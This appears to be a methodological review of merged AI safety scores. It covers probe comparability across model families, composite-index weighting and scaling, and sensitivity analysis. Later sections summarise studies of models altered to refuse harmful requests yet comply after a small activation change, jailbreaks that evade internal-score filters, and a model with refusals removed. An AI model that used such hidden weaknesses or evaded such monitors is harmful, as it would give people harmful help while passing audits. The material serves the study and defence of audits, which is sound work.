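Harm probes seem to work in more than one model, at least for recognizing harmful requests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. Khatri and Chan's *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* (2026) is a reproducibility study of harm probes across model families. According to Li and colleagues, it tests how well probes classify harmful prompts and how consistently researchers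 can extract the activations. Successful classification would show that each family represents something about harm, which is close to configural invariance, but it wouldn't show that a probe score of 0.7 means the same thing in Llama and Qwen.

On the second task, Khatri and Chan found that changing the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together) hardly altered the activations for prompts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) extended this test to 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three models. Changing the batch size or numerical precision never changed a probe's accuracy on prompts by more than 0.47 percentage points. Activations from generated text were less stable because rounding differences sometimes changed the words a model generated. When the words changed, so did 12.9% of the probes' classifications. Auditors who want repeatable scores should therefore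 take activations from the prompt where possible.

Khatri kept the software fixed, whereas *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports results from rerunning stored probes in the researchers' current software environment. The probes were meant to halt attacks in which someone writes the start of the model's response for it. Results for five of seven models stayed within two percentage points of the original figures, but the stored probe for Mistral-7B halted only 12% of 40 attacks, compared with 82% originally. A retrained probe halted 80%, but it used layer 1 instead of layer 11. Retraining at layer 11 also gave a different direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to the stored one (1 would mean the same direction). Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two probes measure the same quantity, even within one model.

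### Ranks, controls and a reference version

An auditor can remove some of these differences by calculating a statistic within each model before comparing models. For the sycophancy score, the statistic could be the chance that a prompt with an expert has a higher attribution share than a prompt without one. This is an AUROC, so stretching or shifting a model's whole scale leaves it unchanged.

The statistic also doesn't measure the size of the difference. Suppose one model has a share of 0.31 on every expert prompt and 0.30 on all other prompts, while a second has 0.90 and 0.30. Both get a perfect 1.0, although the expert's presence hardly affects the first model's share.

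A control prompt could have a stranger with no expertise make the same claim in a text of the same length. Subtracting the control's share from the expert's removes the intercept ν, as long as ν is the same for both prompts. The difference still depends on the loading λ, so its units are specific to each model.

The auditor can also compare an updated model with an earlier version of itself. If the update doesn't change ν or λ, the average change in I equals λ times the change in S, so the auditor can tell whether deference rose or fell even without knowing λ. An update that changes how the model phrases its answers, or which layers produce them, may also change ν or λ.

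### The Silent Alarm protocol

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, combine all three remedies in a protocol for measuring how well a model recognizes dangerous requests. It relies on the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model is holding ready to say. The protocol has four steps:

1. For each layer, estimate how a small change in the activations carries through to the final layer, averaged over 100 ordinary texts.
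2. Run each test prompt and stop before the model writes anything. Use the estimates from step 1 to turn each layer's activations into a ranking of tokens, and keep the top 100.
3. Count how many of these tokens are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", in several languages. Add up the counts across layers to get a total, T.
4. Compare the totals for dangerous and benign prompts:

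SafetyAUC = P[T(dangerous prompt) > T(benign prompt)]

The 313 dangerous prompts come from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The 320 benign ones use alarming words in harmless requests, so a model that reacts only to vocabulary should score poorly. The comparison within each model matters because raw counts vary widely between models. Dangerous prompts average 525 safety words in Gemma 2 9B and 220 in Qwen3-1.7B, which has fewer layers.

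Prosvirnin and colleagues tested six models, including one version of Qwen3-4B with its refusals removed and another, called SafeRL, with extra safety training. They used a separate model to grade how harmful the responses to the dangerous prompts were.

| Model | SafetyAUC (95% interval) | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 (0.965 to 0.984) | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 (0.961 to 0.983) | 4.8% |
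| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 (0.969 to 0.988) | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 (0.872 to 0.922) | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 0.976 (0.965 to 0.985) | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 0.593 (0.544 to 0.640) | 90.4% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that ranking models by SafetyAUC agrees with ranking them by harm rate once they allow for how particular models respond. The published values give only limited support for this. The Pearson correlation between SafetyAUC and harm is −0.93, but it weakens to −0.27 without the model that had its refusals removed. The Spearman correlation across all the models is −0.37. Four models have nearly identical SafetyAUCs, but their harm rates run from 2.2% to 34.5%. SafetyAUC clearly identifies the model without refusals and is lower for the smallest model, but it can't rank the rest.

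SafeRL is the hardest case. Its developers penalized unnecessary refusals, so it usually calls the request illegal and then offers an alternative. A detector that looks for refusal phrases counted no refusals, which shows that behavioral scores can also lack invariance. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the grader misclassifies these long answers as harmful help, but they also cite SafeRL as a model that recognizes danger and discloses harmful information anyway. If the grader is wrong, the harm rates aren't comparable across models. If SafeRL does give harmful help, a high SafetyAUC doesn't mean a model is safe. People could settle this by reading a sample of the responses.

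The protocol also produces a score that clearly lacks invariance. Prosvirnin and colleagues repeated the calculation with words that suggest compliance, such as "sure" and "provide". Gemma scored higher than Qwen3-8B on this measure, which is meant to reflect willingness to help with dangerous requests (0.662 compared with 0.242), although Gemma refused more of those requests (95.8% compared with 75.4%). The researchers attribute Gemma's score to the vocabulary of polite refusals, and they warn that the compliance measure can mislead in comparisons between model families. Using ranks and benign controls didn't prevent this.

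They also used the protocol to compare each model before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. SafetyAUC differed by at most 0.011 between the 16-bit originals and the 8-bit versions. With 4 bits, it fell by 0.041 for Qwen3-1.7B, rose by 0.086 for the model without refusals, and changed by at most 0.006 for the others.

A second statistic, safety headroom, is SafetyAUC minus the compliance score's excess over 0.5. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret only changes in headroom within a model, because the compliance score includes an offset from each model's style of refusing. Headroom fell by 0.044 to 0.088 in the 4-bit versions of the three standard Qwen3 models, mostly because the compliance score rose. Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend holding back a version when its headroom falls, on the theory that internal damage can appear before harmful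 responses do. But judged harm didn't rise in any of the three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, which lost the most headroom, it fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. New attacks might still reveal damage, but these results include no case where a drop in headroom preceded more harmful responses.

### Probes that don't depend on coordinates

Another remedy is to choose a kind of probe that can recover the same information however a model arranges its activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start with two models that give identical output scores for every input. They prove that, under certain conditions, the models' final-layer activations can differ only by an affine map:

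h′ = Ah + b

Here h and h′ are the two models' activations, A is an invertible matrix that mixes the coordinates, and b is a constant shift. Both arrangements support the same behavior, so neither is more correct than the other.

Suppose a model stores (h₁, h₂), where h₁ represents the property of interest. An equivalent model might store (h₁ + h₂, h₂). A probe limited to one coordinate can read the property in the first model but not in the second. A linear probe can read it in both, because in the second model it can subtract the second coordinate from the first.

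Lee and Kondor then ask which families of probes always have such a counterpart. They also require the probes to be shallow, meaning that they belong to a finite-dimensional linear space, so that a probe can't learn the task by itself. The only families of single-score probes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates. Probes limited to a few coordinates fail because their success can depend on how information happens to be arranged across the coordinates.

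This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but it doesn't make their scores comparable. The theorem guarantees that a matching probe exists, but training may not find it. Many researchers penalize large weights when they train probes, and the effect of that penalty depends on the coordinates. Scores can also differ in scale, since doubling all of a probe's weights doubles its scores without changing their order. Finally, the exact result covers only the final layer of models that behave identically, while auditors want to compare models that behave differently.

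Lee and Kondor's second result is more useful for building a common scale. If the probes on two models produce the same set of scores across inputs, the auditor can discard every direction that none of the probes use. A linear map then matches what remains, even if the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. Lee and Kondor used this method to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels from Mistral, and could see where the match between the models was incomplete. A transferred monitor keeps its original scale, unlike one trained from scratch. An auditor must still check that equal scores correspond to equal behavior in both models.

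### Models trained after the score

A safety score is most useful if it works on future models, but there is little evidence that internal scores can. Messenger held out each of the 14 models in turn, set the activation scanner's thresholds using the other 13, and then applied them to the held-out model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly.

The Silent Alarm protocol requires re-estimating the Jacobian lens for each model. Its word list includes only tokens that appeared in the six models' readouts, so a later model that represents danger with other words could appear not to recognize the danger. Prosvirnin and colleagues say their results don't justify a universal cutoff for SafetyAUC, and they recommend setting a minimum relative to an approved reference model.

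Scaling every part of the score from 0 to 1 across a pool of models doesn't solve the problem either, because the same value can still mean different things for different parts.

### Which comparisons a merged score permits

An auditor may rank models by a merged score only after showing that equal values mean the same thing across model families. If the score is meant to measure a tendency to defer, models that defer equally on a separate behavioral test should get about the same I in every family. If the score is meant to predict an outcome, models with the same M should have about the same outcome rate in every family, including families the auditor didn't use to set the weights. None of the internal measures described here has passed such a test, so for now auditors should rank models by B and report I separately.

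Tracking one model over time with a merged score may require weaker conditions than comparing different models. The auditor has to keep the prompts, controls, software, and probe or attribution method fixed, and rerun the earlier version alongside the new one. They should also check that the interpretability score, I, moves in the right direction on versions with known differences in behavior. The result supports a claim that deference has risen or fallen since the reference version, but not that it is lower than in a competitor's model.

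Neither comparison of merged scores is valid if the auditor retrains the probe or chooses a new layer for each version without a common reference to link the scales. A change in M could then come entirely from the new probe.

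## Choosing scales, weights and a formula

Even when both parts of a score are comparable across models, the auditor has to put them on a common scale, choose their weights and pick a formula. Each choice can change which model ranks first.

In a new invented example, higher scores are safer. Behavior is the share of prompts on which a model rejects the expert's wrong claim. The internal score is 1 minus the share of attribution that falls on the expert's text. (These are not the Models X and Y of the earlier example.)

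| Model | Behavior | Internals | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Y leads with equal weights. If w is the weight on behavior, the two models tie when

0.95w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.70w + 0.60(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.40/0.65, or about 0.615. Above that weight, X leads. X is better on behavior by 0.25 and Y is better on internals by 0.40, so the auditor has to decide which difference matters more. Equal weights amount to saying that one point of behavior is worth exactly one point of internals.

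### The dispute over composite indices

Economists and statisticians have argued for decades about how to choose scales, weights and formulas, because governments and international bodies use composite indices to compare countries, universities and hospitals. A standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Rost (2026) followed it in *The Sentience Readiness Index* to build an index of how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI. Rost describes the handbook as a ten-step checklist that starts with a theoretical framework and goes on to the choice of variables, missing data, scaling, weights, aggregation and robustness checks.

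In 2010, the economist Martin Ravallion used the term "mashup index" for a composite whose designer has little theory to go on and is limited mainly by the available data. He objected that such indices contain unstated trade-offs. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so it implicitly sets how much income an extra year of life is worth. A merged safety score has the same problem, since there is no theory for deciding how many refusals should count as much as a probe reading. The objection is strongest when the auditor stipulates the weights and weaker when the auditor fits them to an outcome, because the outcome then determines the trade-off.

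The main defense of composites is that anyone who has to choose one model must weigh the parts against each other anyway. A published formula makes the trade-off visible and applies it consistently to every model. This argument is good when readers share the designer's priorities and can see the separate parts. It is weaker for a public ranking, because readers' priorities may differ. A company that deploys a model in a narrow, well-tested role might care almost entirely about behavior, while a regulator worried about untested situations might want more weight on interpretability evidence.

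### Scales that depend on the competition

Parts often come on different scales. A refusal rate runs from 0 to 1, but a probe's raw score might run from −12 to 30. According to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, the most common remedy is min-max scaling:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the lowest and highest values on a scale come from the models being compared, each model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Each pair of numbers in the table lists behavior first and internals second, and the two are weighted equally.

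| Third model | X, scaled | Y, scaled | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.44, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| W (0.60, 0.00) | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.29, 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Y leads when the third model is Z, and X leads when it is W, although nothing about X or Y has changed. Min-max scaling divides each part by its range, so a part with a narrow range gains weight. With Z in the pool, the ranges are 0.45 for behavior and 0.40 for internals. Equal weights on the scaled values are then equivalent to a behavioral weight of

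(1/0.45) / (1/0.45 + 1/0.40) ≈ 0.47

on the original scale. With W, the ranges are 0.35 and 0.60, and the equivalent weight is 0.63, just past the tipping point of 0.615.

Standardization produces the same reversal. Y leads X by 0.45 to −0.05 when the pool includes Z, and X leads Y by 0.55 to 0.50 when it includes W. Paruolo and colleagues add that standardization may work poorly when a few values are extreme, and that it makes successive editions of an index harder to compare if the mean and spread change.

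The composite in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* shows how much a model's score can depend on which other models are in the study. It applies min-max scaling to each of its four sub-scores before taking the geometric mean, so a model that comes last on any of them gets 0 overall. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0 and Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20. Llama is second to last on three of the sub-scores, ahead of only Qwen, so if Qwen had not been in the study, Llama's composite would have been 0 with the same responses.

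Fixed anchor points avoid this. The auditor can use the natural limits of a rate, 0 and 1, or the scores of two reference models that are rerun in every audit. The choice of anchors still affects the implicit weights, but adding a new competitor can't change those weights.

### Weights and actual influence

A part's weight is also a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. As an earlier section showed, a part whose scores vary little across models can have a large weight and almost no effect. Correlations between parts matter too. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates faculty by publications, teaching and administrative work, standardizing all three and weighting them equally. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The squared correlation with the overall rating is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only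 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts about three times as much as publications.

The same arithmetic applies to a score that averages two behavioral tests and one probe. If the tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with the probe, each test has about three times the probe's influence. To give all three equal influence, the auditor would need weights of about 0.27 for each test and 0.46 for the probe.

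Paruolo and colleagues propose a general measure of a part's influence:

Sᵢ = Var[E(M | xᵢ)] / Var(M)

E(M | xᵢ) is the average composite score among cases with a given value of part xᵢ. Sᵢ is the share by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if xᵢ were fixed. When the relationship between xᵢ and the composite is linear, Sᵢ equals their squared correlation. In a study of six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, the weights hardly ever matched the parts' influence as measured by Sᵢ. In most cases, no set of positive weights could have produced the importance that the developers intended.

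The two sub-scores that correlate at 0.996 in the jailbreak composite are an extreme case. In a weighted average, such a pair would have nearly the same influence whatever weights the designer chose, so the only real remedy is to drop one.

The ten-model "Composite Safety" score in *EvalSafetyGap* is a smaller example of indicators' influence differing from their weight. Judging from the published values, the score is the plain average of four behavioral indicators and two indicators of how much a company discloses. Closed models average 0.66 and open-weight models average 0.50. The two disclosure indicators have a third of the weight but account for a little over half of that difference, so a reader who treats the score as a measure of behavior would overestimate how differently the two groups behave.

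These criticisms matter most when a designer presents the weights as measures of how important each component is. If the score is a forecast, the weights only need to make it accurate, and a component can have little influence because it adds little information.

### When equal weights are good enough

The best-known defense of simple weights is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 essay *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes argued that an equally weighted sum of standardized predictors often forecasts outcomes, such as students' academic performance, better than expert judges do. Such a sum also predicts new cases about as well as one with weights estimated from a modest sample, because estimated weights partly fit the noise in that sample.

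The invented example from the section on prediction shows why equal weights can work and when they don't. In this example, behavior correlates with the outcome at 0.60 and internals at 0.40. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the outcome.

| Correlation between the parts | Behavior alone | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
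| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Equal weights lose very little in the first two rows, but in the last row they predict worse than behavior alone. If internals were unrelated to both the outcome and behavior, equal weights would lower the correlation with the outcome from 0.60 to 0.42.

Dawes's argument therefore requires the designer to know that each predictor is useful and whether it rises or falls with the outcome. Auditors rarely have that evidence for internal measures. The argument also doesn't support equal weights in a formative score, because such a score has no outcome to predict.

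Weights matter less when the parts are closely correlated. If one composite gives two standardized parts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another swaps those weights, the correlation between the composites depends on the correlation between the parts. When the parts correlate at 0.8, the composites correlate at 0.97 and rank models almost identically. When the parts are uncorrelated, the composites correlate at only 0.72. Internal evidence therefore has the most to add when it differs from behavioral evidence, but the ranking also depends most on the weights in that case.

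Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a more extreme case in a group of 188 models, where a math benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated at −0.64. They prove that no positively weighted composite of two such benchmarks can correlate above 0.42 with both.

### How far one part can offset another

Formulas differ in how much a strength in one part can make up for a weakness in another. The table applies three formulas to the original values of X and Y, with equal weights.

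| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (B + I) / 2 | 0.575 | 0.65 | Full: a gain of 0.10 in one part always offsets a loss of 0.10 in the other |
| Geometric mean | √(B × I) | 0.44 | 0.65 | Partial: doubling one part offsets halving the other |
| Minimum | The lower of B and I | 0.20 | 0.60 | None: only the weaker part counts |

The geometric mean penalizes a low value more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. X needs a gain of almost 0.05 in behavior to offset a loss of 0.01 in internals. X therefore overtakes Y only if behavior has a weight above 0.78, compared with 0.615 under the arithmetic mean.

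This rule needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which many probe scores lack. Even with such a scale, designers sometimes adjust values to soften the penalty. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) scored countries from 0 to 100 in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. When they tested a geometric mean, they added 50 to each component and subtracted 50 from the result because many countries had zeros. The equivalent adjustment would raise X from 0.44 to 0.51 and leave Y at 0.65. The size of the penalty thus depends on a constant unrelated to either model.

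The minimum rule works only if the two scales match, since it treats 0.60 on behavior as equal to 0.60 on internals. Noise also lowers its result on average. If both scores have a true value of 0.60 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lower of the two will average about 0.54.

More fundamentally, under the geometric mean and the minimum, a low score on one invalid measure can almost determine the composite. X scores low under both rules because of its low internal score. If the internal measure mostly reflects how the model phrases its answers, both rules penalize X, the better-behaved model, for no good reason. An auditor should use these rules only to combine parts that have each passed the tests in earlier sections.

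*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a paper on systems that read invoices and bank statements, gives a short proof of the case against full compensation. The proof starts from any weighted arithmetic mean of parts that run from 0 to 1, in which one critical part has a weight c below 1.

1. Model J scores 0 on the critical part and 1 on everything else, so its total is 1 − c.
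2. Model K scores b on every part, where b is above 0 but below 1 − c, so its total is b.
3. J ranks above K, although K is better on the critical part.

With a weight of 0.5 on behavior, a model that adopts the wrong claim every time can score 0.50 and beat a model that scores 0.40 on both parts. A larger weight on behavior reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. At 0.9, the first model scores 0.10 and still beats one that scores 0.05 on both parts.

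Other formulas have the same weakness, although Lonkar's proof doesn't cover them. Under the geometric mean, a model with 0.25 on behavior and 1.00 on internals scores 0.50, and again beats a model with 0.40 on both. Under the minimum, a model with 0.50 on both beats one with 0.90 on behavior and 0.40 on internals. A model that scores 0.60 under the minimum has at least 0.60 on both parts, but a higher-ranked model may still behave worse than a lower-ranked one.

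A benchmark of AI agents provides a real example. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, gave agents 263 tasks that involved risky third-party add-ons. Their safety score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the agent avoided unsafe actions, and how often it warned the user. The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance even more than the geometric mean does:

score = 2 × avoidance × warning / (avoidance + warning)

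Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 80.97, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.54, although Opus acted unsafely slightly less often (17.11% of tasks compared with 17.87%). The unsafe rates differ by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. A larger reversal is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini scored 73.00 and Haiku 59.78, even though Gemini acted unsafely in 70 tasks and Haiku in 54. Gemini ranks higher because it warned users much more often. That ranking may suit someone who reads every warning, but not someone who leaves an agent running unattended.

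Lonkar's solution is to set a maximum error rate for each critical part and use the composite only to rank systems that meet all the limits. The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, because a small test with no errors proves little. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the upper 95% limit on its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

It takes 299 tests without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Messenger's study used 20 harmful requests, and even if none produced an error, that would only show that the rate is below about 14%.

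### How fragile published rankings are

Sha and Zhao tested the effect of weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six capability benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and re-ranked 4,576 models with each set. The top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once.

The 38% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because many of the random weightings gave some benchmarks almost no weight, which few people would defend. The top model changed in 12% of trials when Sha and Zhao kept the weights close to equal, and in 63% when they let the weights vary widely. But even 12% is a lot for a ranking that people read mainly to see which model comes first.

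The choice of benchmarks mattered more than their weights. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so the leaderboard in effect counts one ability twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro left the overall order much the same, but the leading model fell to fourth. That model also ranked 441st on the math benchmark, so its high average may not help someone who needs a model for math.

Missing data can also make a ranking fragile. *EvalSafetyGap* flags 13 of its 70 values as estimates, and a second table, which uses a broader definition, lists 27 as indirect. Only two of the ten models have a directly reported value for resistance to 100 repeated attacks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 differ by 0.008 on the composite, so an error of 0.06 in one estimated value could reverse their order. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends repeating the analysis with complete cases only and with several plausible values for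 each missing value, but it doesn't report having done so. It also advises readers to keep capability, behavior and disclosure separate.

A ranking that is robust to changes in weights can still be unreliable, as Rost's index of 31 jurisdictions shows. Equal weights produced almost the same ranking as the original weights (correlation 0.995), as did a geometric mean (0.982). This stability is unsurprising because the index's six parts are correlated. But language models supplied the initial scores, and when Rost repeated the scoring for 15 jurisdictions, the average standard deviation was 4.39 points, which is larger than the United Kingdom's 2.25-point lead over the European Union.

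Rost therefore recommends relying on broad tiers instead of ranks. Tiers help, but a country that scores near a boundary can still move between them. For example, the United States is in the tier that starts at 40, but its repeated scores ranged from 38.5 to 50.3.

### A good example of robustness checks

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* covers 135 countries and has some of the most thorough checks among recent AI indices. Its auditors computed the ranking in 47 ways. They combined seven scaling methods, three sets of weights and two formulas to produce 42 versions, and used five methods based only on ranks or pairwise comparisons for the rest. They also recalculated the index without each indicator in turn, and compared using estimates for missing data with using zeros.

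Scaling had little effect as long as the formula was an arithmetic mean. Weights mattered more, and using a geometric mean was among the choices that changed the ranking most. Filling gaps with zeros moved most countries very little, but it moved Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by at least ten places.

Adeleke and colleagues publish an interval of ranks for every country. Norway is first throughout its interval. China ranks 42nd, with an interval from 40 to 72, and South Africa ranks 77th, with an interval from 48 to 79. Because these two intervals overlap so much, the difference of 35 places between China and South Africa means little.

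The one serious weakness of this practice is that the published intervals exclude geometric means, which changed the ranking most. The intervals come from 15 versions that use linear scaling and arithmetic means, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that the other versions depart from the index's design. That is reasonable if the design is well justified, but readers may most need to know whether it was the right design. An auditor of a merged safety score should also publish the wider intervals.

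### A sensitivity protocol

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out a general method for such tests in 2005. The analyst lists every uncertain choice in an index, varies them all together, and observes how the results change. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the ranks vary, and sensitivity analysis finds out which choices are responsible. For a merged safety score, the steps could be:

1. Before computing any scores, list the defensible options for each choice: the prompts, the grader, the attribution method or probe layer, the treatment of missing values, the scale, the weights and the formula.
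2. Compute the ranking for every combination, or for a few thousand random ones. Resample the prompts each time so that the results also include measurement error.
3. Report each model's median rank and the interval that contains 90% of its ranks. For each pair of models that readers are likely to compare, report how often each one leads.
4. Calculate how much each choice contributes to the variation.
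5. Leave out each part of the score in turn, and each model if the scale depends on the pool.
6. Publish the separate parts, the weights and each part's actual influence alongside the result.

Suppose an auditor comparing models X and Y considers four behavioral weights, two formulas and three scales defensible. Combining these choices gives 24 versions of the composite score, and X leads in 8 of them.

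| Choice | Versions in which X leads | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Original values: 1 of 8; min-max with Z: 1 of 8; min-max with W: 6 of 8 | 39% |
| Behavioral weight | 0.4: 0 of 6; 0.5: 2 of 6; 0.6: 2 of 6; 0.7: 4 of 6 | 25% |
| Formula | Arithmetic: 5 of 12; geometric: 3 of 12 | 3% |

The last column gives Sᵢ, calculated by scoring each version 1 if X leads and 0 if Y leads. The remaining third comes from combinations of choices. The scale matters most because W is in the pool, and W's presence is not evidence about X or Y. The auditor should therefore fix the scale first. On the original values, X leads in only 1 of 8 versions, the one with an arithmetic mean and a behavioral weight of 0.7.

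The auditor also needs to decide when to withhold a ranking, and a reasonable rule is to do so if the comparison it is meant to settle reverses in more than 10% of the defensible versions. The 10% is a convention, so the auditor should commit to it and to the list of versions in advance. Otherwise the auditor could easily drop inconvenient versions afterwards. By this rule, the auditor shouldn't publish a ranking of X and Y even with a fixed scale, because the order reverses in 1 of the 8 versions, or 12.5%. The auditor can still report that X is better on behavior by 0.25 and that Y is better on internals by 0.40.

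## What to do when behavior and internal evidence conflict

A composite score is least informative when its parts disagree. In an invented example where higher scores are safer, Model F scores 0.95 on behavior and 0.25 on internals, and Model G scores 0.25 on behavior and 0.95 on internals. Both average 0.60, as does a model that scores 0.60 on each part. The geometric mean and the minimum are also the same for F and G. But the two models need different responses. F's auditor has to find out whether the internal measure is wrong or the behavioral tests missed a problem, while G's developer should fix its bad behavior before release, whatever its internals look like.

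An average can hide the most in the middle of the scale. If both parts run from 0 to 1 and have equal weights, the largest gap between them that is consistent with an average of M is

largest gap = 2 × the smaller of M and 1 − M

Two scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.95 can differ by at most 0.10, but two that average 0.60 can differ by as much as 0.80.

### Safe behavior with weak safeguards

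In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests but comply after a small change to their activations. They then audited each altered model alongside its original. Static audits observe a model as it is, while intervention audits change its internals and record the effect on its behavior.

One static audit counted how many harmful requests each model answered. Another used a probe trained on the original model to distinguish refusals from harmful responses. The table gives the original model's value first and the altered model's second.

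| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Gap between the probe's scores for harmful responses and refusals | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Harmful requests answered after a small targeted change to the activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Vulnerability score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |

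The static audits gave each altered model about the same result as its original, or a slightly better one, but the interventions clearly distinguished the altered models from the originals. Random changes of the same size led to harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts, so general fragility doesn't explain the difference.

The vulnerability score measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of interference. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

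vulnerability = loss of harmlessness / log(1 + size of the change)

A separate model rates the harmlessness of responses before and after the change, and the score is the median across prompts.

A merged safety score should have given the static probe no weight here, because the probe couldn't distinguish the altered models from the originals. It should have given the vulnerability score a negative weight, but even that wouldn't have been enough. Jiang and colleagues also trained openly harmful versions of the models, which had vulnerability scores near zero because they had no harmlessness left to lose. Suppose an auditor takes a weighted average of the behavior score and 1 minus the vulnerability score. If the openly harmful Llama complies with every request, it gets 0 for behavior and about 1 for internals, while the altered Llama gets 1 and 0.29. The altered model ranks higher only if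 behavior has a weight above about 0.42. A low vulnerability score is therefore reassuring only for a model that already behaves well.

The weakness matters more if attackers can access the model's internals. Anyone can change the activations of a model with public weights, but customers who use a model through a chat window can't. The altered Llama was also easier to attack with text alone. Automatically generated adversarial prompts succeeded on 13 of 25 harmful requests, compared with 4 of 25 for the original.

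These models are evidence that the conflict is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Jiang and colleagues also audited five released models, four of them safety-aligned and one with its safety alignment removed. None of the four aligned models showed a large effect, although Qwen2.5-7B answered 16 of 60 harmful requests after a targeted change, compared with 8 of 60 after a random one.

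### Internal scores that rank successful attacks in reverse

A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some filters try to block jailbreaks by reading a model's internals before it responds. Researchers usually validate these filters by checking whether they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether a filter validated this way also catches the jailbreaks that succeed.

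The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak. They scored every prompt with a classifier that uses the model's attention, which is how much the model draws on each part of the prompt. They then let the model respond and had another model judge whether the response was harmful.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the jailbreaks raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful responses from 5% to 27%. The internal score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, though its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. But among the 100 harmful requests inside jailbreaks, its AUROC for predicting which attacks succeeded was only 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), meaning that successful attacks usually got lower harm scores than failed ones.

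Luo and colleagues then set the filter's threshold so that it blocked about 5% of harmless requests. At that threshold, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. That is still about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have stopped, but someone who saw only the AUROC of 0.803 would expect much better protection.

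Reversing the score wouldn't fix the filter. A reversed score would usually rank successful attacks on Llama above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.780, but it would also block harmless requests first, because those have the lowest harm scores. So the internal part needs a positive weight for recognizing harmful requests and a negative one for predicting which of them will succeed. A negative weight wouldn't suit every model either. With each model's own internal score, the AUROC for predicting success was 0.078 on Qwen but 0.470 on Mistral, where the right weight would have been about zero.

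One plausible explanation is that a model tends to refuse when it recognizes harm, so attacks succeed when recognition is weak. A high recognition score would then count against the request but in favor of the model. The Silent Alarm protocol, for example, counts recognition of danger in a model's favor. An auditor who reuses a filter's measure in a model-level score may therefore have to reverse its sign. A related explanation, which Luo and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that jailbreaks weaken the signs of harm and separately change what governs compliance.

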